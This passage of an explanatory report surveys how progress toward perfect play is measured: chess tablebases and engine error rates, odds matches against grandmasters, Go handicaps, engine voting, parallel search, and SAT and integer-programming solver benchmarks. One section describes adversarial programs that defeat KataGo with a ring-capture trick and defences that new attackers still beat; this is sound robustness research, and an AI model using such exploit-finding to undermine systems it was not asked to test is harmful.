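No one can count true errors in a full chess position, because its game value is unknown. Researchers can only compare a player's moves with those of a stronger engine, which also makes errors. A correspondence player who commented on Felten's post suggested running engines on endgames that computers have solved, where researchers can count errors exactly.

Felten credited Regan with research showing that top engines make few errors and with estimating that perfect play would rate about 3600. Felten put Stockfish at about 3400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. A 100-point gap would give AlphaZero an expected score of 36% against a perfect player. On Felten's reasoning, AlphaZero would then play about 72% of its games without error. At 50 moves per game, that works out to about one wrong move in 150. Because this error rate is calculated from the assumed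 3600 rating, it checks that the numbers are consistent but is not independent evidence for that rating.

### Felten's forecast and what followed

Felten observed that the best ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year and predicted that they could keep rising for only a couple of years before levelling off. If 3600 was the ceiling, Stockfish would have reached it in four years and AlphaZero in two.

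Ratings kept rising, with Stockfish 13 at 3547 in July 2021 and Stockfish at 3652 on the CCRL list in April 2026. The latest rating is about 250 points above Felten's figure of 3400, a gain of about 30 points a year over a little more than eight years. Since July 2021 the gain has been closer to 22 points a year, less than half the rate Felten described. The figures may come from lists with different opponents and computers, so the slowdown is only approximate, but they show no sign of a complete stop within a couple of years.

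A rating of 3652 is also above Felten's estimated ceiling of 3600. This would prove the estimate too low if both numbers were on the same scale, but they may come from different pools of players. The comparison still rules out treating 3600 as a fixed limit, though it doesn't establish where the limit is.

List ratings can also keep rising after the best engines have stopped beating each other from the starting position, because engines can still gain points by beating weaker opponents more often. In April 2026, Stockfish led Leela on the CCRL list by 208 points, which predicts a score of 77%. In the 100 bonus games of 2024, Stockfish scored 50% because every game was a draw. The versions and hardware differed, so the two results are not a strict test of the formula, but it would be hard to guess such a large rating gap from those draws.

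Draws distort measurements of progress less when the unit is compute. In the Stockfish project's one-minute games, the software improvements made after 2021 were worth about four doublings of compute, while correspondence players with the latest engines went from winning a few games per final to winning none on the board. Felten's forecast was premature for ratings, but it describes results between the strongest players from the normal starting position fairly well.

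## Checking play against solved positions

Ratings and draw rates compare players with each other, so they can't reveal a mistake that every player makes. When only a few pieces remain, a tester can check each move against an independent standard called a **tablebase**, which lists the game value of every position with that few pieces.

### Building a table backwards

The ending of king and queen against king has fewer than 40,000 arrangements if mirror images count as one. A program lists them all, with either side to move, and marks every checkmate. It then works backwards one ply at a time, as in this example.

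| Pass | White | Black | To move | Why the program marks the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | King c6, queen b7 | King b8 | Black | Black is checkmated |
| 2 | King c6, queen h7 | King b8 | White | The queen can give mate on b7 |
| 3 | King c6, queen h7 | King c8 | Black | The only legal moves, to b8 and d8, both allow mate |
| 4 | King c5, queen h7 | King c8 | White | The king can move to c6, giving the position above |

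With White to move, a position is won if any legal move leads to a marked position. With Black to move, it is lost only if every legal move does. The program repeats these passes until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws. No win in this ending takes more than ten moves. *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (Regan, 2010) describes a seven-piece ending in which the program marked the last win on its 1,034th pass, after months of computing. White needs 517 moves in that position to force a winning capture.

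Captures lead to smaller endings, so programmers have to build the smaller tables first. Pawns add dependencies because they can promote. According to Lichess' *Op1*, a programmer needs 175 other eight-piece tables before building the one for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce this number to 8, but some of the values would then be wrong.

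A new piece can stand on about 60 empty squares, so adding one multiplies the number of positions in each ending by roughly 60. The number of endings grows too, because the new piece can be of any type and belong to either side. The piece counts below include kings and pawns, and the sizes are for Syzygy, a widely used compressed format.

| Pieces | Positions | Growth | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
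| 3 | 368 thousand | – | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 340 times | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 207 times | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.79 trillion | 146 times | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 112 times | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38.2 quadrillion | 90 times | about 2 PB (estimate) |

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the seven-piece Syzygy tables in 2018, as revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. A team in Moscow had already used a supercomputer to build seven-piece tables in 2012, but those took up 140 TB because they stored the number of moves to mate.

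The eight-piece tables are incomplete. Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas have put about 69 TB of tables online for positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, so Bourzutschky could compute these tables without most of the others. The tables online cover only 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) dates the Lichess announcement to February 2026 and mentions an eight-piece win that takes 584 moves.

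Lichess describes the full eight-piece set as "not on the horizon", but a contributor to the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* expects someone to generate it eventually. The contributor estimates that building the tables with pawns would need about 4 TB of memory and that the whole set would take up 1 to 2 PB.

### Counting mistakes

The tester samples positions from a tablebase, switches off the player's access to it and asks the player for a move in each position. A move is a mistake if it makes the game value worse for the player. The tester should leave out positions where all legal moves have the same value, because no mistake is possible there.

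Moves that only lengthen a win should be counted separately from moves that change the game value. If White could win in 20 moves and chooses a move that makes it 25, the game value is still a win. The number of lengthening moves depends on how the table measures distance. Suppose White can either capture a rook and mate two moves later, or ignore the rook and mate in two moves. Ignoring the rook is shorter if the table measures distance to mate, but capturing it is shorter if the table measures distance to the next winning capture.

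Slow moves can still turn a win into a draw under the 50-move rule. The tester has to decide whether this rule applies, since some tables ignore it. Testing one move per position also won't show whether a player keeps preserving a win without making progress. To check this, the player has to play out the ending against the table's best defence.

Counting changes of game value also misses moves that make the opponent's task easier. Regan gives an example from the 2010 world championship match, in which Viswanathan Anand captured a pawn with the wrong rook and allowed Veselin Topalov an easy draw. The better capture would also have left a drawn position, so the table records no mistake. But after the better capture, Topalov might have erred and reached a position where Anand could force mate in 99 moves. Regan guessed, for illustration, that this capture would have given Anand a 20% chance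 of winning.

### Which positions to sample

A random sample from a table differs greatly from the endings people play. In a complete eight-piece table, about one position in 77 would have a pair of opposing pawns, compared with about half of those in real games.

Using random positions can bias the error rate in either direction. Many are easy, for example because a queen can be captured for free, and these lower the error rate. Others could hardly arise in a sensible game, and a network trained on games may play them badly because its training data included few like them. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) instead takes its positions from large databases of recorded human games. This measures performance in endings that occur in real games, although the players' earlier decisions affect which endings those are.

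A useful baseline is the error rate of a player who picks legal moves at random. If 19 of 20 legal moves keep a win, random play errs 5% of the time, so a 1% error rate is less impressive than in a position where only one move wins. Testers should break results down by ending and by this baseline, because a single average depends heavily on how many easy positions are in the sample.

### What the tables revealed about human play

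In the 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne played king and queen against king and rook, with Ken Thompson's table defending. The longest win in this ending takes 35 moves to mate, but Regan recounts that Browne failed to win within the 50 allowed. Regan mentions a defence with the rook on the third rank that the player with the queen has to know how to break.

The tables also overturned accepted theory. In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a knight could hold a draw against two bishops by setting up a fortress, a position the attacker can't break into. The tables showed that the bishops generally win, though mate can take 78 moves. The ending of queen and bishop against two rooks was also thought to be a draw, but it turned out to be a win. In 1988, FIDE extended the 50-move limit to 75 moves for several endings because the tables contained such long wins, but it restored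 the original limit in 1992.

The new eight-piece tables show errors by some of the best players in history. Tigran Petrosian, a former world champion, had a winning position against Viktor Korchnoi in 1976, but the game ended in a draw. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Kasparov had only one drawing move at a critical moment, and analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. Lichess chose these games as examples, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors occur. But *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* finds that even the world's best players have "non-trivial error rates" in positions covered by the tables.

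### Leela without and with search

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested two Leela Chess Zero networks on every position where a mistake was possible in nine three- and four-piece endings. One network was an early version after 60 training updates, and the other was the best of its generation up to May 2021. Haque (2021), a master's thesis of the same title on the same experiments, added the early network's results at 800 and 1,600 simulations. It also added a 1% sample of one five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen.

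The percentages below are the share of moves that changed the game value. The four-piece figures combine six endings with 20.6 million positions.

| Simulations per move | Early network, four pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 10.0% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.83% | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.56% | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.39% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

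In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes in 54,031 positions without search and none with 400 simulations.

In the four-piece endings, the strong network made 714 mistakes with 400 simulations, 249 with 800 and 89 with 1,600, a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 per doubling. The early network's mistakes fell by a factor of only about 1.5 per doubling, so extra search helped the strong network more. The five-piece factors were 1.7 and 1.9. The error rates show no sign of diminishing returns over these two doublings, although so few mistakes remain that the improvement would be hard to detect in match results. Tournament engines search far more than 1,600 positions per move, so their error rates should be lower still.

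These small percentages add up over an ending. If mistakes were independent and each move were as difficult as those in the five-piece sample, a player without search would make at least one mistake in 53% of 40-move endings. With 1,600 simulations, the figure would be about 1%.

More search can lead to a worse move. In one of the five-piece positions, Leela's network picked a winning move without search, and the search kept that move for the first 36 simulations. It then selected moves that only drew until it had run 80,187 simulations. Because the search averages evaluations, misjudged positions along a line can make it drop a correct move until it searches deeply enough.

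### A newer comparison with Stockfish

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared newer versions of both engines on 17 endings with three to five pieces. The averages below are calculated from the paper's total counts of mistakes made without search.

| Endings | Stockfish 15.1 | Leela 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven four-piece endings | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Six five-piece endings (1% samples) | 1.6% | 1.7% |

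Leela's four-piece rate is almost four times as high as in the earlier test. This doesn't mean Leela got worse, because the endings differed and Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a nominal rating of 2850, well below full strength.

Error rates differ widely between endings, which the averages don't show. In winning positions with a queen and bishop against a pawn, Stockfish erred 0.4% of the time, but with a bishop and knight against a pawn it erred 4.3% of the time. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, it erred 9.6% of the time. Haque's thesis concluded that errors increase strongly with the number of pieces, but its only five-piece ending was chosen partly for its difficulty. Stockfish's average error rates here are almost the same for four and five pieces, so the choice of endings may explain much of the increase in Haque's results.

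Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 positions in four endings where their results had differed most. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela was still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

### What tables add to Stockfish's rating

Developers can also measure how much endgame mistakes weaken an engine by playing it with and without the tables. According to *Useful data*, six-piece tables added 14.5 to 16.5 Elo points to Stockfish versions 6 to 11 in fast games. The gain fell to 7 points with version 12, which introduced the neural network, and to 2.7 ± 1.4 points with version 15.

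*Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) has the newest published result, for version 17.1. It reports a gain of 1.26 ± 1.46 Elo over 50,000 games, which is indistinguishable from zero. A gain of 1.26 Elo would add about two points per thousand games, compared with more than 20 for the older versions. One reader wondered whether lopsided openings had decided most games before the endgame, but 45% of the games were drawn.

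Even seven-piece tables seem to add little. Uski, in *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, relays a reported gain of 1.77 ± 1.53 points over 38,184 games at a minute each plus an increment. Someone replied that the test had used six-piece tables, but it reportedly kept 8.5 TB of tables in memory, and the entire six-piece set takes only 160 GB, so the tables were probably seven-piece, as Uski says.

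Larger tables mattered more to older versions. In tests of a development version of Stockfish 10, four-piece tables added nothing, so the engine evidently lost almost no points through mistakes in four-piece endings. Five-piece tables added about 9 points and six-piece tables about 20. The gain from six-piece tables fell to about 11 points at a longer time control, presumably because the engine could find more of the right moves by searching.

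### Games with a proved starting value

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play. They worked backwards to build tables for all positions with up to ten pieces, and searched forwards from the start until they reached positions in those tables. To prove that a player can draw, a program needs only one good move for that player at each turn, but it must answer every reply by the opponent. This lets it skip most of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions.

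The best programs were already getting the correct result almost every time. In 1992, Schaeffer's program Chinook drew 33 of 39 games with Marion Tinsley, the dominant human player, winning two and losing four. The programs Cake++ and KingsRow drew 620 of 624 games in a 2004 match. Given the proof, such a high draw rate suggests strong play, though both programs could have overlooked the same mistakes.

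Hiroki Takizawa proved in 2023 that Othello is also a draw. Takizawa used an existing program, Edax, to estimate which positions the proof would need, and the estimates were good enough to find a way for each side to avoid losing. In 1997, the program Logistello had beaten the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in all six games of their match. Because Othello is a draw, Murakami must have made at least one losing mistake in every game.

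These proofs establish the value of the starting position but not of every position players might reach, so they can't be used to count every error in an ordinary game. Awari, discussed earlier as Oware, is an exception. Sadmine and colleagues cite work by John Romein and Henri Bal, who solved the game and used the solution to grade two leading programs from the 2000 Computer Olympiad.

### Positions beyond the tables

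A chess game starts with 32 pieces and is usually decided long before a tablebase applies. A player who blunders with 24 pieces on the board may reach a seven-piece ending that is already lost. Every legal move there leaves the position lost, so the tablebase shows no mistakes by the player who lost the game.

Error rates from small endings don't show how close top engines are to perfect play in the whole game. Few-piece endings depend on exact calculation, while positions with many pieces also require judgement about plans whose results lie far beyond the search. The measured rates also vary about tenfold between five-piece endings, so they provide no reliable trend to extend to 32 pieces. The tests are still good evidence that top engines lose little in the final phase.

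*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses a method that can find some errors in full chess positions without a table. It compares Leela's evaluations of 400,000 positions from recorded games with its evaluations of equivalent positions, such as mirror images. Perfect evaluations would agree, so a discrepancy proves that at least one of the two is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because an engine can misjudge a position and its mirror image in the same way. The method therefore can't measure how often an engine chooses a losing move.

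## Testing superhuman players with handicaps, odds and teams

Tablebases cover too few positions to show how far engines are ahead of people in whole games. Ordinary matches can't show it either, because the engine wins almost every point. If draws are ignored, the information one game gives about a rating gap is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the expected score. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.001 at 99.9%, so a tester would need 250 times as many lopsided games as even ones for the same precision.

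The tester handicaps the stronger side with a weaker starting position or less time until the score is about 50%, then reports the size of the handicap. Some organisers let the conditions change during a match. In the match announced in *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* (Kaufman, 2024), the players could lengthen or shorten the time limit after every pair of games.

### From pawn odds to knight odds

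In 2007 the engine Rybka, then the strongest in the world, played eight games against grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest with one of its pawns missing and won 5½–2½. A year later it drew 4–4 with Roman Dzindzichashvili, who had an extra pawn and the first move. In 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura 2½–1½, giving him a different small handicap in each of four games.

A knight was still too large a handicap for Komodo. David Smerdon beat it 5–1 with an extra knight in 2020, although he recalls in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he lost the first game after blundering the piece back in the opening. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that a version called Komodo Dragon won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 games in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

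Developers of Leela Chess Zero then began training networks specifically for odds games. The scores below are in points, with Leela's first. The times are for each human player's clock, with the seconds added after every move.

| Date | Opponent | Leela plays without | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9½–4½ |
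| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | Classical | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8½–½ |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9½–4½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Caruana was second in the world rankings. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong was the only player to win a prize for finishing ahead in 30 consecutive games, and that even Xiong had a losing record on the first day. The post also announced a challenge in which Leela gives up both knights.

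At knight odds, Komodo Dragon scored 33% against grandmasters, which corresponds to a deficit of 120 Elo points. Leela scored 83% against Lenderman, which corresponds to a lead of 280. The difference is 400 points in about four years, while the best engines' ordinary ratings rose by perhaps 100. The opponents differed and the samples are small, but most of the improvement probably came from learning to play at odds.

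### Why expecting mistakes helps

An engine that starts without its queen loses against perfect play whatever move it chooses, so minimax gives it little reason to prefer one move to another. Suppose that after move A almost any reply keeps Black's win, while after move B only one does, and a human finds that reply 60% of the time. Move B then gets the engine out of a lost position in 40% of games, so it may be the better choice even if it also loses a pawn.

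Leela's developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume a weaker opponent. They later tuned networks on games against an engine that imitates strong human players. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed the search as well. An AlphaZero-style search gives more simulations to the replies it finds to be good, so the imagined opponent improves along with the program. After a small number of simulations, Joshi's method fixes the proportions of the opponent's replies and samples from them, so the program can look further ahead while the imagined opponent stays fallible.

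Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, 25 times as much compute made the results worse, because the program found refutations of its own traps. The extra compute helped once the program had a better model of its opponent. But in ordinary chess, Joshi found that assuming a weak opponent leads to weaker play and more decisive games. The break-even handicap therefore measures skill at beating fallible opponents from a bad position, and an engine can gain a lot of that skill without getting closer to perfect play.

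Leela's odds bots may not win only by tricking humans. In the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), one contributor argued that Leela's style works because humans eventually fall for tactical tricks, and that it would probably do less well against engines. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots, replied that avoiding even exchanges is right against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 in material is better than being behind 5 to 4. The bots also did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games, but this only partly supports Kaufman because those programs also imitate human mistakes.

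### Time pressure and closed positions

Liang's match shows how much the clock matters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives Liang's overall result as one win, seven draws and six losses. Liang drew four and lost six of the ten games at three minutes plus two seconds, so the four slower games produced one win and three draws. Benjamin had hours per game and won his match. Leela usually moved in one to one and a half seconds, according to Kaufman's posts in Blass's (2025) forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Benjamin won the first two games, and the organisers raised Leela's limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move after the third. Leela finished ahead over the remaining five games, but five games are too few to show that the extra search was the reason.

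Results also depend on how much room the position leaves for error. Pablo Restrepo, a forum member with a Lichess rating of 2082, played 14 blitz games against Leela at rook odds and scored 2½ points, all from five draws, which is as many draws as Nakamura had. In the draws he posted, he locked the pawns and moved his king between two squares, and Leela could not break through. This tactic gives a much weaker player a fair chance of a draw but almost no chance of a win.

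Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) explains that the bot assumes its opponent is good enough to score 50% at the given odds. It therefore often accepts a draw by early repetition when the opening has gone badly, and weaker players take the draw. In Jerusalem, Leela's results corresponded to a rating of 2321 against the whole rook-odds field but 2417 against the titled players, so a break-even rating depends partly on who plays. Nobody at the tournament won a game with less than 97% accuracy, as judged by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90%.

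### Turning a rating gap into thinking time

The odds games give a rough estimate of how much extra time helps a human. At rook odds, Leela's results correspond to a rating of 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters and 2321 in the Jerusalem games. If Leela played equally well in both, the humans gained about 590 Elo points from the longer time limit. Using only the titled players in Jerusalem reduces the estimate to about 490.

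A 60-move game at three minutes plus two seconds gives each player five minutes. At 90 minutes plus 30 seconds, it gives two hours, which is 24 times as long, or 4.6 doublings. The human gain is therefore roughly 107 to 128 Elo points per doubling. To close a rating gap, a player needs

multiple of time = 2^(gap / gain per doubling).

Nakamura's 14–2 loss at knight odds implies a deficit of 338 Elo points. If each doubling of thinking time is worth 128 points, he would need 2.6 doublings to close the gap, or about 6 times as long. At 107 points per doubling, he would need 3.2 doublings, or about 9 times as long. He should therefore need 30 to 45 minutes per game instead of five to break even.

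By this estimate, Nakamura would be 150 to 250 points above the break-even level with two hours. His rating is about 2800, so break-even would be between 2550 and 2650, which agrees with Kaufman's own estimate of about 2600 for knight odds in classical chess. The two estimates share some evidence, so their agreement is only a partial check.

For larger gaps, the formula assumes too much. A deficit of 1,000 points would need about 220 times as much time at 128 points per doubling, or some 19 hours per game. But suppose each doubling gained only 80% as much as the one before. The total gain from unlimited time would then be

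128 + 102 + 82 + ... = 128 / (1 − 0.8) = 640 points,

and no multiple would close a gap of 1,000. The 80% is an illustration, but the gains measured for Stockfish fell at a similar rate over a few doublings. Time also cannot change the game value. A player in a lost position will lose to a perfect opponent after a minute's thought or a year's.

### Handicaps in Go

In Go, the weaker player receives a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before the other side moves. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, equates two stones to a lead of about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move in overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

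After losing the first game heavily, Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won by 4½ points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin won the third game by 11½ points without a fierce middle-game fight. It also gives Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of that game. KataGo had already won one game from the same handicap, so such an estimate is a poor guide when the players differ in strength.

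Three games are too few to determine the break-even handicap. If the games were independent, a 2–1 result would be consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Faster games suggest a bigger gap for most professionals. In *Go Lives*, Lantz reports that the program FineArt wins about 90% of its games against them at two stones with a minute per move. In *Code Name*, the forum contributor xela expected another set of professional games to start at three or four stones, based on an earlier series against KataGo. Two stones with a large time advantage may therefore be about even for the best player in the world, while other professionals would need more.

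### Average strength and worst-case strength

Some opponents can beat KataGo without a handicap, although they are poor at Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded for beating it. The program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically 99% until about a move before the capture. Training the program took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the program loses to human amateurs.

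KataGo can give the world's best player two stones and win, but a Go expert on the research team who had learned the trick for beating KataGo gave a KataGo bot nine stones and still won. This is another cycle that Elo can't represent, and it also makes the handicap scale hard to interpret.

Extra search helped KataGo surprisingly little against the attacker. It lost 97.3% of its games at 4,096 simulations per move, and still lost 72% of a 50-game sample at 10 million. KataGo gained about 460 Elo points over those 11 doublings, or roughly 41 per doubling. Against other versions of itself, a doubling of speed is worth about 150 to 250 points, according to KataGo's training site. At 10 million simulations, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

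Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences, and new attackers beat them all.

| Defence | Simulations per move | Best new attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train on positions from known attacks (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Train against nine successive attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

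The third defence was a different type of neural network, which also lost to the ring attack, so the original design was not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that shares a player's blind spot never exploits it. But more search defeats some attacks. The attacker's 81% win rate in the last row dropped to 4% when the defender had 4,096 simulations, according to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*.

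Average strength is a player's mean score over some pool of opponents, and worst-case strength is its lowest score against any opponent. A rating measures only the average. KataGo's average improved enormously while its worst case stayed below that of a careful amateur, who would see the threat to the ring of stones. A gain in rating is therefore good evidence of how a player will do against opponents like those in the pool, but weak evidence of how it will do against one who can search for its weaknesses.

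### Can many weaker players replace a better one?

In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people took part, and they had 24 hours to vote on each move. Four young players published recommendations, and many participants analysed the game together on a discussion board, some with engines. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The World played far better than its typical member could have, mostly because it found and followed its best analysis. For much of the game, the voters chose the moves recommended by Irina Krush, one of the four advisers. At move 51 they narrowly preferred a different move, and one participant later claimed to have stuffed the ballot. The result shows that a large group can make a champion work hard, but one game isn't enough to estimate the group's rating.

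Voting among engines is easier to measure. In *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi* (2010), Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues let several programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, vote on each move, and the group outplayed its individual members. That year a system combining four shogi programs by majority vote beat Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading women's professional. In *Further Investigations of 3-Member Simple Majority Voting for Chess* (2013), Spoerer, Okaneya and colleagues found that three chess engines voting together beat the strongest of the three, but the method worked best when the members were close in strength.

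A short calculation shows why voting helps and where it stops. Suppose each of three engines picks the wrong move 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two are wrong together in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of positions. Now suppose that half of each engine's mistakes occur in positions that all of them misjudge. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time, and even a million such engines would be wrong 5% of the time. Many copies of KataGo would likewise vote to build the ring.

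People could once improve on chess engines' play by choosing between them. Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician and amateur player, beat grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 in 1997 by selecting from moves that chess programs proposed. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also used engines. The amateurs were skilled at knowing which engine to consult and which lines to check. This skill now adds much less, as the drawn games in correspondence chess show.

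### More processors or more time

Processors that share one search can use each other's results along the way, unlike players that search separately and vote at the end. They still gain less than a single processor given proportionately more time. A single processor can do the work of several by switching between their tasks, but the reverse isn't always possible because some steps depend on earlier results. In alpha-beta search, for example, processors that start on some replies before those results are available do work that a sequential search would have skipped.

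Robert Hyatt (1997) measured this with the program Cray Blitz in *The Dynamic Tree-Splitting Parallel Search Algorithm*. The last two columns use the chess programmers' rule of thumb that doubling the time adds 70 Elo points.

| Processors | Speed-up | Gain from the processors | Gain from the same multiple of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 132 | 140 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 191 | 210 |
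| 16 | 11.1 | 243 | 280 |

The loss of efficiency grows with the number of processors. Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, and its designers estimated that the full machine used them at only 8% to 12% efficiency. That is equivalent to 38 to 58 perfectly used chips, or 5 to 6 doublings of speed over a single chip instead of nearly 9.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar curve for AlphaGo. With thinking time fixed, going from one graphics processor to two raised its rating from 2,181 to 2,738. Going from 8 to 280, along with many more ordinary processors, raised it from 2,890 to 3,168, or about 54 points per doubling. These figures reflect both the declining value of extra search and the overhead of coordinating it. Separating the two would require a matching experiment with longer thinking times.

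## Measuring progress in SAT and integer-programming solvers

Solvers don't need opponents, so a researcher can run a program from 1996 and one from 2019 on the same problems and compare them directly. The result still depends on which problems are chosen and how long each program may run.

### Two small problems

A SAT formula is usually a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or". A solution has to make every clause true. Here is an instance with three variables:

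(a or b), (not a or b), (not a or c), (not b or not c)

If a is true, b and c must be true, and then (not b or not c) fails. So a must be false, which makes b true and c false. This assignment satisfies all four clauses.

An integer program asks for the whole numbers that give the best total within certain limits. Suppose a workshop earns 5 on each table and 4 on each chair. A table takes 3 planks and 1 tin of varnish, a chair takes 2 planks and 2 tins, and the workshop has 12 planks and 6 tins. With x tables and y chairs, the problem is to

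maximise 5x + 4y, subject to 3x + 2y ≤ 12 and x + 2y ≤ 6.

If the workshop could sell fractions of furniture, this would be a linear program, which is much easier to solve. The best plan would be to make 3 tables and 1½ chairs, earning 21. Rounding down to 3 tables and 1 chair earns 19, but 4 tables and no chairs earn 20. Many practical problems require whole numbers for only some of the variables, and solvers treat these mixed problems the same way.

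### How SAT solvers became faster

The crudest method tries all 2^n assignments of n variables. In the early 1990s, most solvers combined backtracking with propagation. Such a solver guesses a value for one variable, then looks for clauses that only one remaining variable can make true, and sets that variable to make the clause true. If a clause turns out false, the solver goes back and tries the other value. In the example, guessing that a is true leads to a contradiction at once, so the solver never tries values for b and c separately.

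Clause learning became the dominant method in SAT solvers in the late 1990s. Suppose setting a variable a to true always leads to a contradiction, and the solver sets 20 unrelated variables before it guesses a. Plain backtracking can run into the same contradiction for every combination of those 20 variables, up to about a million times. A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction back to a and adds the clause (not a) to the formula, so it doesn't guess that a is true again. It can also jump back past the unrelated guesses.

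Modern solvers restart often so they can try more promising variables first, dropping their current guesses but keeping what they have learned. They also simplify the formula before the search (preprocessing) and during it.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran programs by Donald Knuth that implement methods from different periods in a uniform style. On 200 instances, with 15 minutes for each on a 2019 computer, Knuth's backtracking solver finished 4, or 45 with preprocessing. His clause-learning solver finished 98, or 104 with preprocessing. Preprocessing added 41 instances for the backtracking solver but only 6 for the clause-learning solver, so the value of an improvement depends on what the solver can already do. Differences of a few instances mean little, since the backtracking solver finished 6 on a 1999 computer, 2 more than on the 2019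 one.

### How solvers handle whole numbers

Integer-programming solvers use branch and bound. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and finds that the best plan earns 21, so no whole-number plan can earn more. That plan has 1½ chairs, so the solver splits the problem in two. The workshop can earn at most 18 if it makes at least two chairs, and at most 20⅔ if it makes no more than one. Earning 20⅔ would take 3⅓ tables, so the solver splits this second case again. The most the workshop can earn is then 19 with three tables or fewer, and 20 with four or more. The best whole-number plan therefore earns 20, and the solver finds it by solving five linear programs.

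Cutting planes can reduce the branching. Adding the two limits gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, so x + y is at most 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, x + y is at most 4. This extra limit excludes the plan with 1½ chairs without excluding any whole-number plan. Solving the linear program again gives four tables and no chairs without branching.

Presolving simplifies the problem before any of this begins. If the workshop also had a rule against making more than ten tables, the solver could delete that rule, because there are only enough planks for four.

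### Counting solved instances and measuring speed-ups

Competitions often count how many instances a solver solves within a time limit. A study of progress may instead report a speed-up, the factor by which solution times fell on a fixed set of instances.

Counting solved instances is informative only if many instances are slightly too hard for existing solvers. *cuPDLPx* (2025) compares programs that solve linear programs on graphics processors. On one set of 383 instances, the original program already solved 376, so the count had little room to rise. The newest program solved 382 and cut the average solution time from 11.1 to 4.4 seconds.

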